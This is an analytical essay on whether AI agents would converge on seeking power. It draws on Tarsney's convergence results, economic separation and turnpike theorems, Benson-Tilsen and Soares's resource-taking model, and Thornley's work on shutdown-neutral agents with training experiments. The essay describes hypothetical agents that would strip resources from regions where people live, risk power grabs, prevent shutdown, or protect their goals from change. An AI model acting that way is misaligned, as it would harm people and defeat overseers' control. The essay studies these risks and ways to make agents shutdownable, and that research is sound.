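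Tarsney argues that several of the usual instrumental goals are examples of inclusion or interiority. An agent that has been destroyed can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other lotteries available too. Free information can't reduce the available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Money or energy may help an agent achieve whatever it wants. These examples are idealized, and Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices open some possibilities while closing off others.

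### Caring about the route

Doing nothing can replace being destroyed only if the agent doesn't care which happens. In Gallow's grand world decisions, doing nothing and being destroyed are different worlds, so the agent might care. In that case, neither position contains the other's lotteries, so Proposition 2 no longer applies.

Suppose the traveler cares about which agency it uses as well as which city it reaches. If the values of the six combinations of agency and city are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the probability that the traveler chooses the agency that lets it name a city falls from 100 percent to about 60 percent. Gallow's limit of 50 percent doesn't apply, because the traveler has a further choice after picking that agency.

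Tarsney discusses a similar problem with "non-consequentialist" preferences. An agent might be so averse to seeking power that it refuses to do it even when it would lead to better outcomes. If an observer can't rule this out, no goal is absolutely convergent. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think it is more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Tarsney therefore suggests that power could still be weakly or strictly convergent, though he leaves a full analysis for later work.

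An agent that cares only slightly about the agency would choose almost as predictably as one that cares only about the city. An observer can therefore predict the choice with anywhere from about 60 percent confidence to near certainty, depending on how much the agent cares about the route. The observer needs some evidence about this part of the agent's terminal goals.

### Positions that power cannot rank

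Even when an agent cares only about outcomes, power doesn't always determine which position it will choose. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no ranking of every possible position can be both weakly convergent and, wherever it ranks one position above another, strictly convergent. His proof compares the power to rule out an outcome with the power to make one more likely.

With three cities, the first agency lets the traveler rule out one city and gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. The second lets the traveler raise one city's probability to 3/5 and gives each of the other two 1/5. An easily pleased traveler gives two cities a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. For this traveler, ruling out the third city is worth 1, while raising the probability of a favorite is worth 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A traveler who is hard to please gives one city a utility of 1 and the other two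 0. For this traveler, raising the favorite's probability is worth 3/5, while ruling out one of the other cities is worth 1/2.

A random traveler will almost certainly choose the first agency if nearly all travelers are easily pleased, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, because the conditions don't specify how the utilities are distributed. An observer who knows only that the conditions hold can't tell which agency a random traveler is more likely to choose.

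If the utilities are independent and uniform, the observer can again predict that the traveler will probably prefer the first agency. That agency is better if the traveler's middle city is more than a third of the way from the worst city to the best in utility, which has a probability of two thirds. The observer still doesn't need to know which cities the traveler likes, but does need some idea of how much better the best city is than the others. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power derived without information about where agents' goals come from will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict which positions agents choose.

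### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks these limits matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no other position can be better for it. Another position is just as good only if it already lets the agent guarantee one of its favorite outcomes.

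The travel example can show how much risk an agent would take. Suppose the traveler will go to a random city unless it tries to gain the power to choose its destination. If the attempt fails, the traveler goes to the city it likes least. Let the best city have utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one b. A random city has expected utility (1 + b)/3, so the traveler makes the attempt if the risk of failure is below (2 − b)/3.

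Since b is between 0 and 1, every traveler makes the attempt when the risk is below one third, and none does when it is above two thirds. If the utilities are independent and uniform, half of all travelers make the attempt when the risk is 50 percent.

A smaller gain in power justifies less risk. Suppose success only lets the traveler name a city that will then have a probability of one half, which is worth 1/2 + b/4. Every traveler makes the attempt when the risk is below one ninth, half do at one fifth, and none does above one third. As with the umbrella, an observer can be certain of the traveler's choice when the risk is low or high, but has to rely on assumptions about the traveler's goal in between. With absolute power at stake, every traveler makes the attempt when the risk is below one third, which is three times the limit for the smaller gain.

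Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney points out that expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. It can still be less attractive than an alternative that is already excellent, such as the agency that lets an easily pleased traveler rule out the one city it dislikes. If future AI agents live among many others of comparable strength, as people do now, seeking power may be risky and may close off things they want, such as a quiet, private life (Tarsney's example). In that case, he thinks, convergence might be of little use in predicting what they will do.

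Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI agent would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and stood to lose a lot by failing. Answering this requires a justified distribution over the agent's goals and an estimate of how much it could lose. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He adds that the exact probability may not matter for safety, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about.

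Another open question is whether an agent that gains power has to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power to get what it wants depends on the others being unable to prevent it. Someone who predicts that an AI will seek power therefore has to know how far its goals conflict with other people's before predicting that it will try to disempower them.

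## Results from economics in which the best means do not depend on the ends

In some economic models, an observer can predict a choice with certainty without assigning probabilities to the agent's possible goals. The classic case comes from *The Theory of Interest* (1930), in which Irving Fisher considered how people choose investments when they can borrow or lend as much as they like at a single interest rate.

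### Patient and impatient owners

Suppose a project costs $100 now and returns $120 in a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The present value of that $120 is the amount that would grow to $120 in a year if lent at 10 percent, which is 120/1.1, or about $109. This is more than the $100 cost, so every owner who wants more money to spend should accept the project.

An impatient owner who has $100 and wants to spend everything today can put the $100 into the project, borrow $109 and spend that. A year later, the $120 from the project repays the loan with interest. A patient owner who wants to spend everything next year will have $120, instead of the $110 they would get by lending out their $100. An owner who wants to spend some money in each year can spend about 9 percent more in both. All three choose the same investment and differ only in how they borrow or lend.

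Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* divides it into two claims, that the investment decision doesn't depend on the owner's preferences and that it doesn't depend on how the owner finances the investment. Under the theorem, an owner should keep investing until the return on the next dollar falls to the interest rate. If the interest rate is between 8 and 12 percent, every owner with four $100 projects that return 20, 15, 12 and 8 percent should take the first three.

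Present value requires no assumption about how common each preference is, unlike POWER, which averages over reward functions. With the project, an owner can afford any pattern of spending that was possible without it and have money left over. This resembles Tarsney's interiority condition, under which nearly every agent prefers the same option.

The prediction fails when owners can neither borrow nor lend. Such an owner has to choose between $100 today and $120 next year. A patient owner will accept the project, but one who would need at least $130 to make the wait worthwhile will refuse.

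Fisher's own example is a piece of land that the owner can use for farming, forestry or mining. Farming brings in $450 a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and then $500 a year forever. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine is exhausted. The table gives Fisher's figures for the present value of each use.

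| Use of the land | Interest rate 5% | Interest rate 4.5% | Interest rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Forestry | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |
| Mining | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |

At an interest rate of 5 percent, even an owner who wants a steady income should choose mining. By lending out part of the early receipts, this owner can turn the mine into an income of $455.50 a year forever, more than the $450 from farming. At 4.5 percent every owner should farm, and at 4 percent every owner should plant trees. An observer can therefore predict the choice without knowing how patient the owner is, but must know the interest rate, and an error of half a percentage point can make the prediction wrong.

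The interest rate depends partly on how patient people are. Fisher assumed that each person is too small a part of the market to affect the rate. Society as a whole has nobody outside it to borrow from, so its members' preferences affect how they use their land and capital. An observer can ignore one owner's preferences only because the interest rate reflects everyone's.

### The turnpike

Turnpike theory began with planners who differ in the stocks of goods they want an economy to end up with, rather than in when they want to spend money, as Fisher's owners do. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name in a 1958 book, comparing economic growth to a journey through a network of minor roads with a turnpike, or fast highway, running alongside. The best route for a short trip may not use the turnpike, but on a long enough trip "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike",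 even if this adds some distance at each end (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*).

Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, studied planners who care only about the stocks they have at the end of the plan. He proved that, under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the turnpike, the mix of goods that lets the economy grow fastest, for all but a limited number of periods. That limit doesn't depend on how long the plan is.

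Suppose an economy grows by 10 percent a year with its fastest-growing mix of steel and grain, and by at most 5 percent with a noticeably different mix. One planner wants to end up with mostly steel and another with mostly grain. Either can switch to the fastest-growing mix at the start and to the mix they want at the end, and the two switches together use up 40 percent of the economy's value. After T years, a planner who does this has 0.6 × 1.1ᵀ times the original value, while one who keeps a noticeably different mix throughout has at most 1.05ᵀ times. Both planners therefore do better by using the fastest-growing mix if their plans last 11 years or more.

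The same figures limit how long a best plan can stay off the turnpike. Each year away from it reduces the final value by a factor of at least 1.1/1.05. After 11 such years, the loss would slightly exceed the 40 percent lost in the two switches. A best plan therefore spends at most ten years away from the fastest-growing mix, whether it lasts 20 years or 1,000. An observer who picked a year at random from the 1,000-year plan could be at least 99 percent sure that the economy was near that mix, without knowing whether the planner wanted steel or grain, which would become obvious only near the end.

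In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved turnpike theorems for economies in which conditions change over time, without assuming that a steadily growing path is optimal. Turner and colleagues cite this work as an earlier study of convergence, along with research on how different animals evolved flight independently.

Engineers and mathematicians later proved similar results for optimal control, the problem of steering a system at the lowest total cost. Trélat and Zuazua give a theorem for systems that respond linearly to the controls, with costs that grow with the square of the distance from a desired state and control setting. If the plan has length T and is long enough, the system's distance from the turnpike at time t is at most

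C × (d₀ + d₁) × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))).

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances of the starting and final states from the turnpike. C and ν are positive constants that don't depend on those states or on T. For example, if C and ν are both 1 and the two distances add to 10, the limit halfway through the plan is about 0.13 when T is 10 and 0.0009 when T is 20.

This theorem lets the starting and final states vary but keeps the costs along the way fixed. The turnpike is the state with the lowest cost to stay in, so an agent with different preferences about what happens along the way can have a different turnpike. Radner's result is similarly limited, because it covers planners who disagree about the final stocks but not those who also care about how much people consume in the meantime.

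There can also be more than one turnpike, even when the plan is long. In one of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, two steady states, at about 0.06 and 1.96, have the same objective value. When the system has to finish at 1, the best path stays near the lower state if it starts below a threshold between 1.16 and 1.17, and near the higher one if it starts above it. An observer who measured the starting state slightly wrong could predict the wrong turnpike. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) examines other problems in which the turnpike depends on the starting state.

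In other examples, the best path never settles at one point. It can keep circling, or it can move chaotically within a ring-shaped region. In the chaotic case, an observer can predict that the system will spend most of its time in the ring, but may be unable to predict where in the ring.

### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask when an AI agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require resources or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, including technology, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. Each region's final state has a utility, and the agent maximizes the sum. The agent is indifferent to a region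 whose states all have the same utility.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that gives back the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to making solar panels, which takes energy at first but pays it back later. Suppose a region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't take resources away from the agent's plans elsewhere. They prove three theorems about it:

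- **Theorem 1:** If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from it.
- **Theorem 2:** If those resources would also let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 3:** The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

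Theorem 1 predicts little, because taking the resources might be no better than leaving them. Theorem 2 allows a prediction with certainty. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 in the other regions without this region's resources, and 130 with them. Then every optimal strategy takes some of the resources, whatever the agent would use them for. By Theorem 3, this is also true if the region's own state can change the agent's utility by at most 20. If it can change the utility by 50, the theorem doesn't apply, and an observer has to find out what the agent wants to happen in the region.

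These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes some resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model, the Bit Universe, to show how much it might take. Each region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may give more weight to those in some regions than in others.

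Suppose each region has 100 bits. The agent gives no weight to one region, h, and some weight to every other region. If the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, every optimal strategy burns at least 99 of the 100 bits in h. An observer can predict this without knowing how the agent ranks the other regions. But if the other regions contained only ten zeros, ten units of energy would fix them, and the agent would have no reason to burn the rest of h.

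An agent that gives some weight to h is harder to predict in detail. It will leave at most one 0 there, because if there were two, it could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Whether it burns a particular 1 depends on the weights and on what else it could burn.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine that people live in region h. They conclude that a powerful agent like this would not leave them alone. If it were indifferent to h, it would use up their surroundings, and if it were not, it would rearrange them to suit its own values. Thorstad finds the first case unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little about their welfare. He also points out that the designers presumably choose how much weight the agent gives h, and could easily make it large. The agent would then have reason to move resources into h.

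A large weight would help only if the agent valued the right things in that region. In the Bit Universe, a large weight would make the agent produce more 1s in h, whether or not the people there wanted them. Thorstad also suggests telling the agent to ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. This could work even if nobody could fully specify what people want, but the agent would have to estimate their judgments well and keep following the instruction.

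### When the ends matter again

The results all require that the agent can turn resources into what it wants. Fisher called his assumption of unlimited, risk-free borrowing and lending "a violent one". He described owners whose entire wealth is in young forests and who can't borrow against it. They would have to sell some land or starve, so they might prefer a use that pays sooner even if its present value is lower. On Econlib, the economist Jack Hirshleifer limits the separation theorem to "perfect competition and complete markets". Markets are complete when people can trade income for any future date and any circumstances.

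Even in an imperfect market, the owner's preferences don't always matter. Suppose owners can lend at 10 percent but have to pay 25 percent to borrow. If a $100 project returns $130 in a year, every owner should accept it, because its present value is $104 even at 25 percent. If it returns $105, every owner should refuse, because lending the $100 would bring in $110. If it returns between $110 and $125, as the original project does with its $120, the choice depends on when the owner wants to spend the money.

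An owner's attitude to risk need not affect whether a project is worth taking if the owner can sell the risk. Suppose a $100 project returns $240 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If people will pay 45 cents today for a promise of $1 on heads, the owner can sell 240 of these promises for $108, fund the project, and keep $8 however the coin lands. Without a market for such promises, a cautious owner may refuse the project while a gambler accepts it.

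Fisher's theorem also requires the market to be large compared with the agent. An agent that owned most of the economy couldn't borrow much from anyone else, and its preferences would affect the interest rate. The theorem therefore becomes less useful as an agent grows more powerful, whereas Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power. These claims are compatible because an agent with absolute power could produce whatever it wanted without trading for it.

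An agent may also care about the means themselves. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a landowner who plants trees instead of mining gives up $290 of present value. An owner who would pay more than that to have a forest will plant one. Theorem 3 similarly compares how much an agent cares about a region with how much it could gain by taking the region's resources. To predict the choice, an observer needs only an upper limit on how much the agent cares about the means. Gallow's model has no such limit, because Sia may care about its own acts as much as about anything they lead to.

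The best means can also depend on how long a plan runs and how heavily it discounts the future. In the steel and grain example, the detour isn't worthwhile for plans of ten years or less. Heavy discounting can have a similar effect even in an endless plan, and in some growth models it makes the best path cyclical or chaotic. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't discount the future and can decide when to stop, so it loses nothing by gathering resources first. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver milk as soon as possible, would lose by the delay. A short horizon affects Fisher's owners less as long as they can trade. Someone with a year to live can still profit from planting a forest by selling it to someone who will be alive when the trees are ready.

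A high cost can change the prediction without making it less certain. If the project that returns $120 cost $115 instead of $100, every owner would refuse it, because its return is worth only $109 today. The observer can subtract the cost from the return because both are in money. But if taking resources put something else at risk, such as the agent's good relations with people, the observer would have to know how much the agent cared about that.

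Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a superintelligent agent would probably find Earth's resources worth taking. They note that each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that living things store about ten times that much energy per square meter. Finding more energy in space wouldn't by itself make the agent leave Earth alone, because it could take both. In their model, the agent trades with people only when trade brings in more than force. They think this is reasonable to expect unless the agent is much more powerful than all of humanity.

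The theorems can't establish how many resources it would take to overpower people, which is an empirical question. Like the theorems about Markov decision processes, the model assumes that agents choose optimally, so it can't predict when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. Their result also relies on specific rules about how regions change and produce resources, as Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.

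## Agents whose goals are indeterminate or change

In most of the models so far, the agent has a definite and lasting goal, even when the observer doesn't know what it is. If a goal doesn't determine how some outcomes compare, an observer can't predict the agent's choice by assigning probabilities to possible goals. The observer can still check whether the same choice would be best under every way of completing the goal.

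### Goals as sets of utility functions

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent an agent whose goals are indeterminate. Standard expected-utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries. The economists dropped this assumption, kept the others, and proved that the agent's preferences then correspond to a set of utility functions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree, the agent has no preference between the two.

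Having no preference is different from being indifferent. A traveler who is indifferent between Paris and Rome will choose Paris if offered $10 to go there. A traveler with no preference between them may still have none after the same offer, because one of the utility functions representing the traveler's goals may favor Rome by more than $10 is worth.

Suppose agency L sends a traveler to Paris, Rome or Oslo with probability 1/3 each. Agency R starts with the same probabilities but lets the traveler move 10 percentage points of probability from any city to any other. However, with probability c, R makes a mistake and sends the traveler to Oslo.

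If we scale each utility function so that the best city has utility 1 and the worst has 0, L is worth m, the average utility of the three cities. With R, the traveler moves 10 percentage points of probability from the worst city to the best, so R is worth (1 − c)(m + 0.1) + c × o, where o is the utility of Oslo. If Oslo is worse than average, R is better when c is below 0.1/(0.1 + m − o). If Oslo is average or better, R is always better.

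| Utility of Paris, Rome, Oslo | R is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 3/23, about 13% |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 1/6, about 17% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3/13, about 23% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 100% |

The first row is the worst case for R. Below a risk of 3/23, every utility function favors R, except those that value all three cities equally. Above 3/23, some functions favor R and others don't. An observer who doesn't know the traveler's goal can therefore predict R with certainty when the risk is 10 percent, but not when it is 15 percent. The case with no risk is an example of Tarsney's Proposition 2.

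The prediction does not automatically extend to an agent with an indeterminate goal. R is better than L under each utility function if that function determines where the 10 points go, but the traveler can only move them once. Suppose the goal consists of two functions, one giving Paris 1, Oslo 1/2 and Rome 0, and the other giving Rome 1, Oslo 1/2 and Paris 0. L is worth 1/2 under both. Moving 10 points from Rome to Paris raises the value to 0.6 under the first function but lowers it to 0.4 under the second. No other move helps under both, because each city's two utilities add up to 1. Even if R carries no risk, the traveler has no plan for using it that is better than L under both functions, and might just as well choose L.

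This changes if the functions agree even a little. Suppose the traveler can't rank Paris and Rome but likes both better than Oslo. One function assigns Paris, Rome and Oslo the values 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other assigns them 1/2, 1 and 0. L is again worth 1/2 under both. If the risk is 5 percent, choosing R and moving 10 percentage points of probability from Oslo to Paris is worth 0.57 under the first function and about 0.52 under the second. A rational traveler will therefore not choose L, even though it can't rank Paris and Rome.

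A goal can also leave the timing of actions open. *Rational Powers in Action III* points out that baking a cake takes time, and that not everything the baker does in the meantime is a means to the cake. An observer might be confident that there will be a cake by evening but unable to predict whether the baker will be mixing batter or answering the phone at ten past three.

### Agents that are unsure what they will want

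The traveler with two opposed utility functions would have reason to choose R if it expected to make up its mind before moving the 10 points. The economist David Kreps studied this kind of situation in 1979 by considering people who choose between menus, or sets of options from which they will pick later. Someone who knows what they will want needs only that option on the menu, but someone who is unsure may prefer a larger menu.

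Kreps made two main assumptions. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and if adding certain options to a menu gains nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu gains nothing either. He proved that a person's ranking of menus then fits the formula

value of a menu = sum over possible future tastes of the value of the best option for that taste.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow. Getting the dish they want is worth 10 and getting the other dish is worth 4. If we weight each taste by its probability, a menu with only fish is worth 7 and a menu with both is worth 10.

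POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. Turner and colleagues used POWER to describe agents that already have a goal, and such agents don't necessarily seek POWER itself. But comparing the two formulas suggests that an agent unsure of its future goal would seek something like POWER directly, though Turner and colleagues did not prove this.

An agent can be more predictable because its goal is not yet settled. Suppose that going left leads to one terminal state and going right leads to a choice of two, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that already has its reward function goes right two thirds of the time. An agent that will learn its reward function only after it moves, and wants to maximize that reward, expects 1/2 from going left and 2/3 from going right, so it always goes right. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample,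 an agent that knows its goal goes to the state with more POWER only one third of the time, but an agent that has yet to learn its goal would always go there.

The result depends on the agent wanting to satisfy its later goal. Ulysses doesn't want to satisfy the desire he will have when he hears the Sirens, so he has his crew take away his options by tying him to the mast. The agent also needs some way of comparing how much each possible goal matters. If it could choose its later goal, it might pick one that is easy to satisfy. If an agent in the dead end could set the reward there to 1, it would do better than an agent choosing between two random rewards, and it would have no reason to seek more options.

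### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Developers may also want an agent to leave some comparisons unsettled. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training AI agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that they would not resist shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an earlier theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or press it itself. Thornley assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after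 a press. An observer therefore needs to know only which of the two the agent prefers to predict what it will do.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the theorems suggesting agents will often try to prevent or cause shutdown all assume complete preferences, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. Such an agent would leave the shutdown button alone only if it were exactly indifferent, and a slightly better result on its task could break the tie. An agent that has no preference because it can't compare the options is less sensitive to small improvements.

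Thornley's condition is called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Suppose an agent can either write a report and shut down early, scoring 5 or 3, or run longer and score 9 or 7. Under POST, it should prefer 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but have no preference between an early 5 and a late 9. "Preference" here only describes choices. The agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

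Outside such simple cases, an agent can usually only change the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, implies that an agent never accepts worse results merely to shift probability between running times. He calls this neutrality. Suppose an agent has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown and a 35 percent chance of a late one, and its work would score 3 if shut down early and 9 if shut down late. The agent could use some effort to reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes its expected score would do it. A neutral agent would not, because its work would score lower at each running time.

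The other conditions are necessary. If POST meant only that an agent had several utility functions that assigned different values to running longer, giving up resources to delay shutdown would score better on some of them and worse on others. An observer then couldn't rule out that the agent would do so.

A neutral agent can still interfere with shutdown as a side effect. For example, an action might raise the agent's scores for two running times from 3 and 9 to 4 and 10, and also cut the chance of an early shutdown from 65 percent to 1 percent. The agent would take the action because it raises the score for each running time. The agent also has no reason to give anything up for a working shutdown button.

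### Training and testing neutral agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested the idea on simple agents in a gridworld, a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They used a reward function that discourages the agent from choosing the same running time again and again. In each run, it multiplies the share of available coins that the agent collects by

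λ^(a − (i − 1)/k).

Here λ is between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible running times, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the running time in question. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two running times in each of its first four runs. If it chooses the longer one again, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81. If it chooses the shorter one, the multiplier is 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't deliberately alternate between running times, so it does best by choosing at random.

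Cullen and colleagues trained more advanced agents this way and tested them in gridworlds they had not seen. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of running time, which is 0 if it always makes the same choice and 1 if it is equally likely to choose either of two. Agents with an ordinary reward function scored 0, while those with the new one scored about 0.75. Agents with the new function also collected about 74 percent of the coins available in their chosen running time, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the others.

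In October 2026, the researchers updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* after finding that the order of the options had partly driven their results with language models. They repeated the experiments with four larger models and put the options in random order. Neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with the new reward function, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. A model that chose one running time in 70 percent of cases would score 0.88.

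They also gave the models choices like the one between expected scores of 5.1 and 5.5, which were unlike any in the training. The share of answers in which the models gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points lower in cases where doing so would gain little. Neutrality therefore carried over only partly to the new setting, and the models were choosing between options described in a prompt rather than facing an actual shutdown.

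A perfectly neutral agent would be as unpredictable as possible when it could choose between two running times without giving anything up, but completely predictable when a sacrifice would only change the odds of each running time. Commenters on Thornley's earlier post *The Shutdown Problem* doubted that anyone could train an AI to have such preferences, and one guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling.

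Thorstad makes a similar objection about performance. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run or 1,000 in a long one, and chose between them at random, it would collect about 500 on average. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will either go to jail or not, and in both cases would rather have kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, and the agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time. But the agent loses coins this way only when it can extend its own run, and people who want 1,000 coins could extend the run for it.

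### When a goal can be abandoned

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to protect their goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require agents to do so, since an agent that has dropped a goal no longer needs the means to achieve it. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and argue that the convergence thesis concerns only the means.

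One reply is that the agent goes wrong earlier, when it decides to drop the goal. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, but could change its goal tonight and bake cakes from tomorrow. Keeping the goal leads to 100 paperclips and changing it leads to 10, so keeping it is a means to something the agent still wants when it decides. Southan and colleagues answer that the shortfall comes only after the agent has dropped the goal, so the agent never fails by a goal it has at the time.

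The reply is convincing for an expected-utility maximizer, which by definition ranks whole futures by its present utility function. But an agent could evaluate its future differently. If it counted only today's paperclips, it wouldn't care whether it changed its goal. If it judged each day by the goal it had that day, it might switch to cakes because they were easier to make. An observer needs to know how an agent evaluates its future before predicting that it will preserve its goal.

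The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what an agent has reason to do from what would be coherent for it to do. Southan and colleagues' argument concerns coherence, so even if it is right, it shows only that an agent can abandon a goal without being incoherent, not that agents will often do so.

An agent's current goal can also give it a reason to change that goal. For example, the owners of an agent that cares only about paperclips might give it much more wire if it came to care about other things too, and it might then make more paperclips than before. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which is about constructing goals that lead an agent to accept updates, defines a test for such incentives. If the goal changes in some future, the test values that future at no more than it would be worth if the goal had stayed the same. If this cap changes which actions are best, the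 agent had an incentive to change its goal.

An agent that expects its goals to change may have different reasons to gather resources. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can use its wire today or lend it out and get back twice as much tomorrow. With probability q it will still want paperclips tomorrow, and otherwise it will use the wire for something else. Lending yields 2q times as many paperclips on average, so an agent that judges by today's goal should lend only if q is above one half. An agent that wants to satisfy its future tastes, as in Kreps's model, could have reason to lend even if q were zero. Learning that an agent's goals are unstable might therefore lead an observer to expect it to gather either more resources or fewer.

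An agent's behavior can also change with context while its goal stays the same. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them if he asks. He thinks an AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down. The request would be evidence that continuing could be harmful. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a disaster. If the agent thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, continuing is worth about 9. If a request raises that chance to 5 percent, continuing is worth about −40, and the agent should shut down. The agent will respond this way only if it cares about the disaster and trusts the person's judgment, so an observer still has to know something about its goal.

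### Whether optimization would make goals definite

If strong optimization gave every capable agent a complete and consistent set of preferences, indeterminate goals would matter less. Omohundro argued that agents would remove circular preferences because they waste resources. Others have extended the argument to gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a traveler has no preference between Paris and Rome, even when one of them comes with $10. The traveler trades a ticket to Paris and $10 for a ticket to Rome, then trades that for a ticket to Paris. Neither trade went against the traveler's preferences, but the traveler is $10 poorer. If training or competition penalizes such losses, capable agents might end up as expected-utility maximizers.

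In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility but is skeptical of this argument for the assumption, and cites criticisms by Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can avoid the loss without forming the missing preference, by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up Paris with $10, the traveler would refuse Paris without the money, and would still have no preference between Paris and Rome. Bales also concluded that the argument fails, because a system could avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility.

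Under Thornley's rule, predicting an agent's choices can require knowing its history. An observer who knows only that the traveler holds a ticket to Rome can't tell whether it would trade that ticket for a plain ticket to Paris, but one who also knows that the traveler gave up a ticket to Paris with $10 can be certain that it would refuse.

Planning ahead can also settle particular choices without settling the whole goal. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and will face two offers. The first gains 10 under one function and loses 1 under the other, and the second does the reverse. The agent has no preference about either offer by itself. But accepting both gains 9 under each function, so an agent that considers them together will accept both. An observer can predict this even if the agent has no fixed way to weigh one function against the other. Other choices would remain unsettled,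 such as whether to accept a single offer that gains 10 under one function and loses 10 under the other.

Training can make an agent's choices more or less random, depending on the reward. In the October 2026 experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, ordinary training on the task score, which favored one running time, made all four language models less random about when to shut down. In Qwen3-14B, for example, neutrality (a measure of this randomness) fell from 0.23 to 0.03. Training the same model with a new reward function that favored variety raised neutrality to 0.80. We can't tell from either result whether the models' other preferences became more definite.

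### Means that become ends

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition would lead agents to value intelligence and keeping options open for their own sake, rather than only as means to other goals. It claims that agents with these values would have an advantage over agents with narrow goals. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral.

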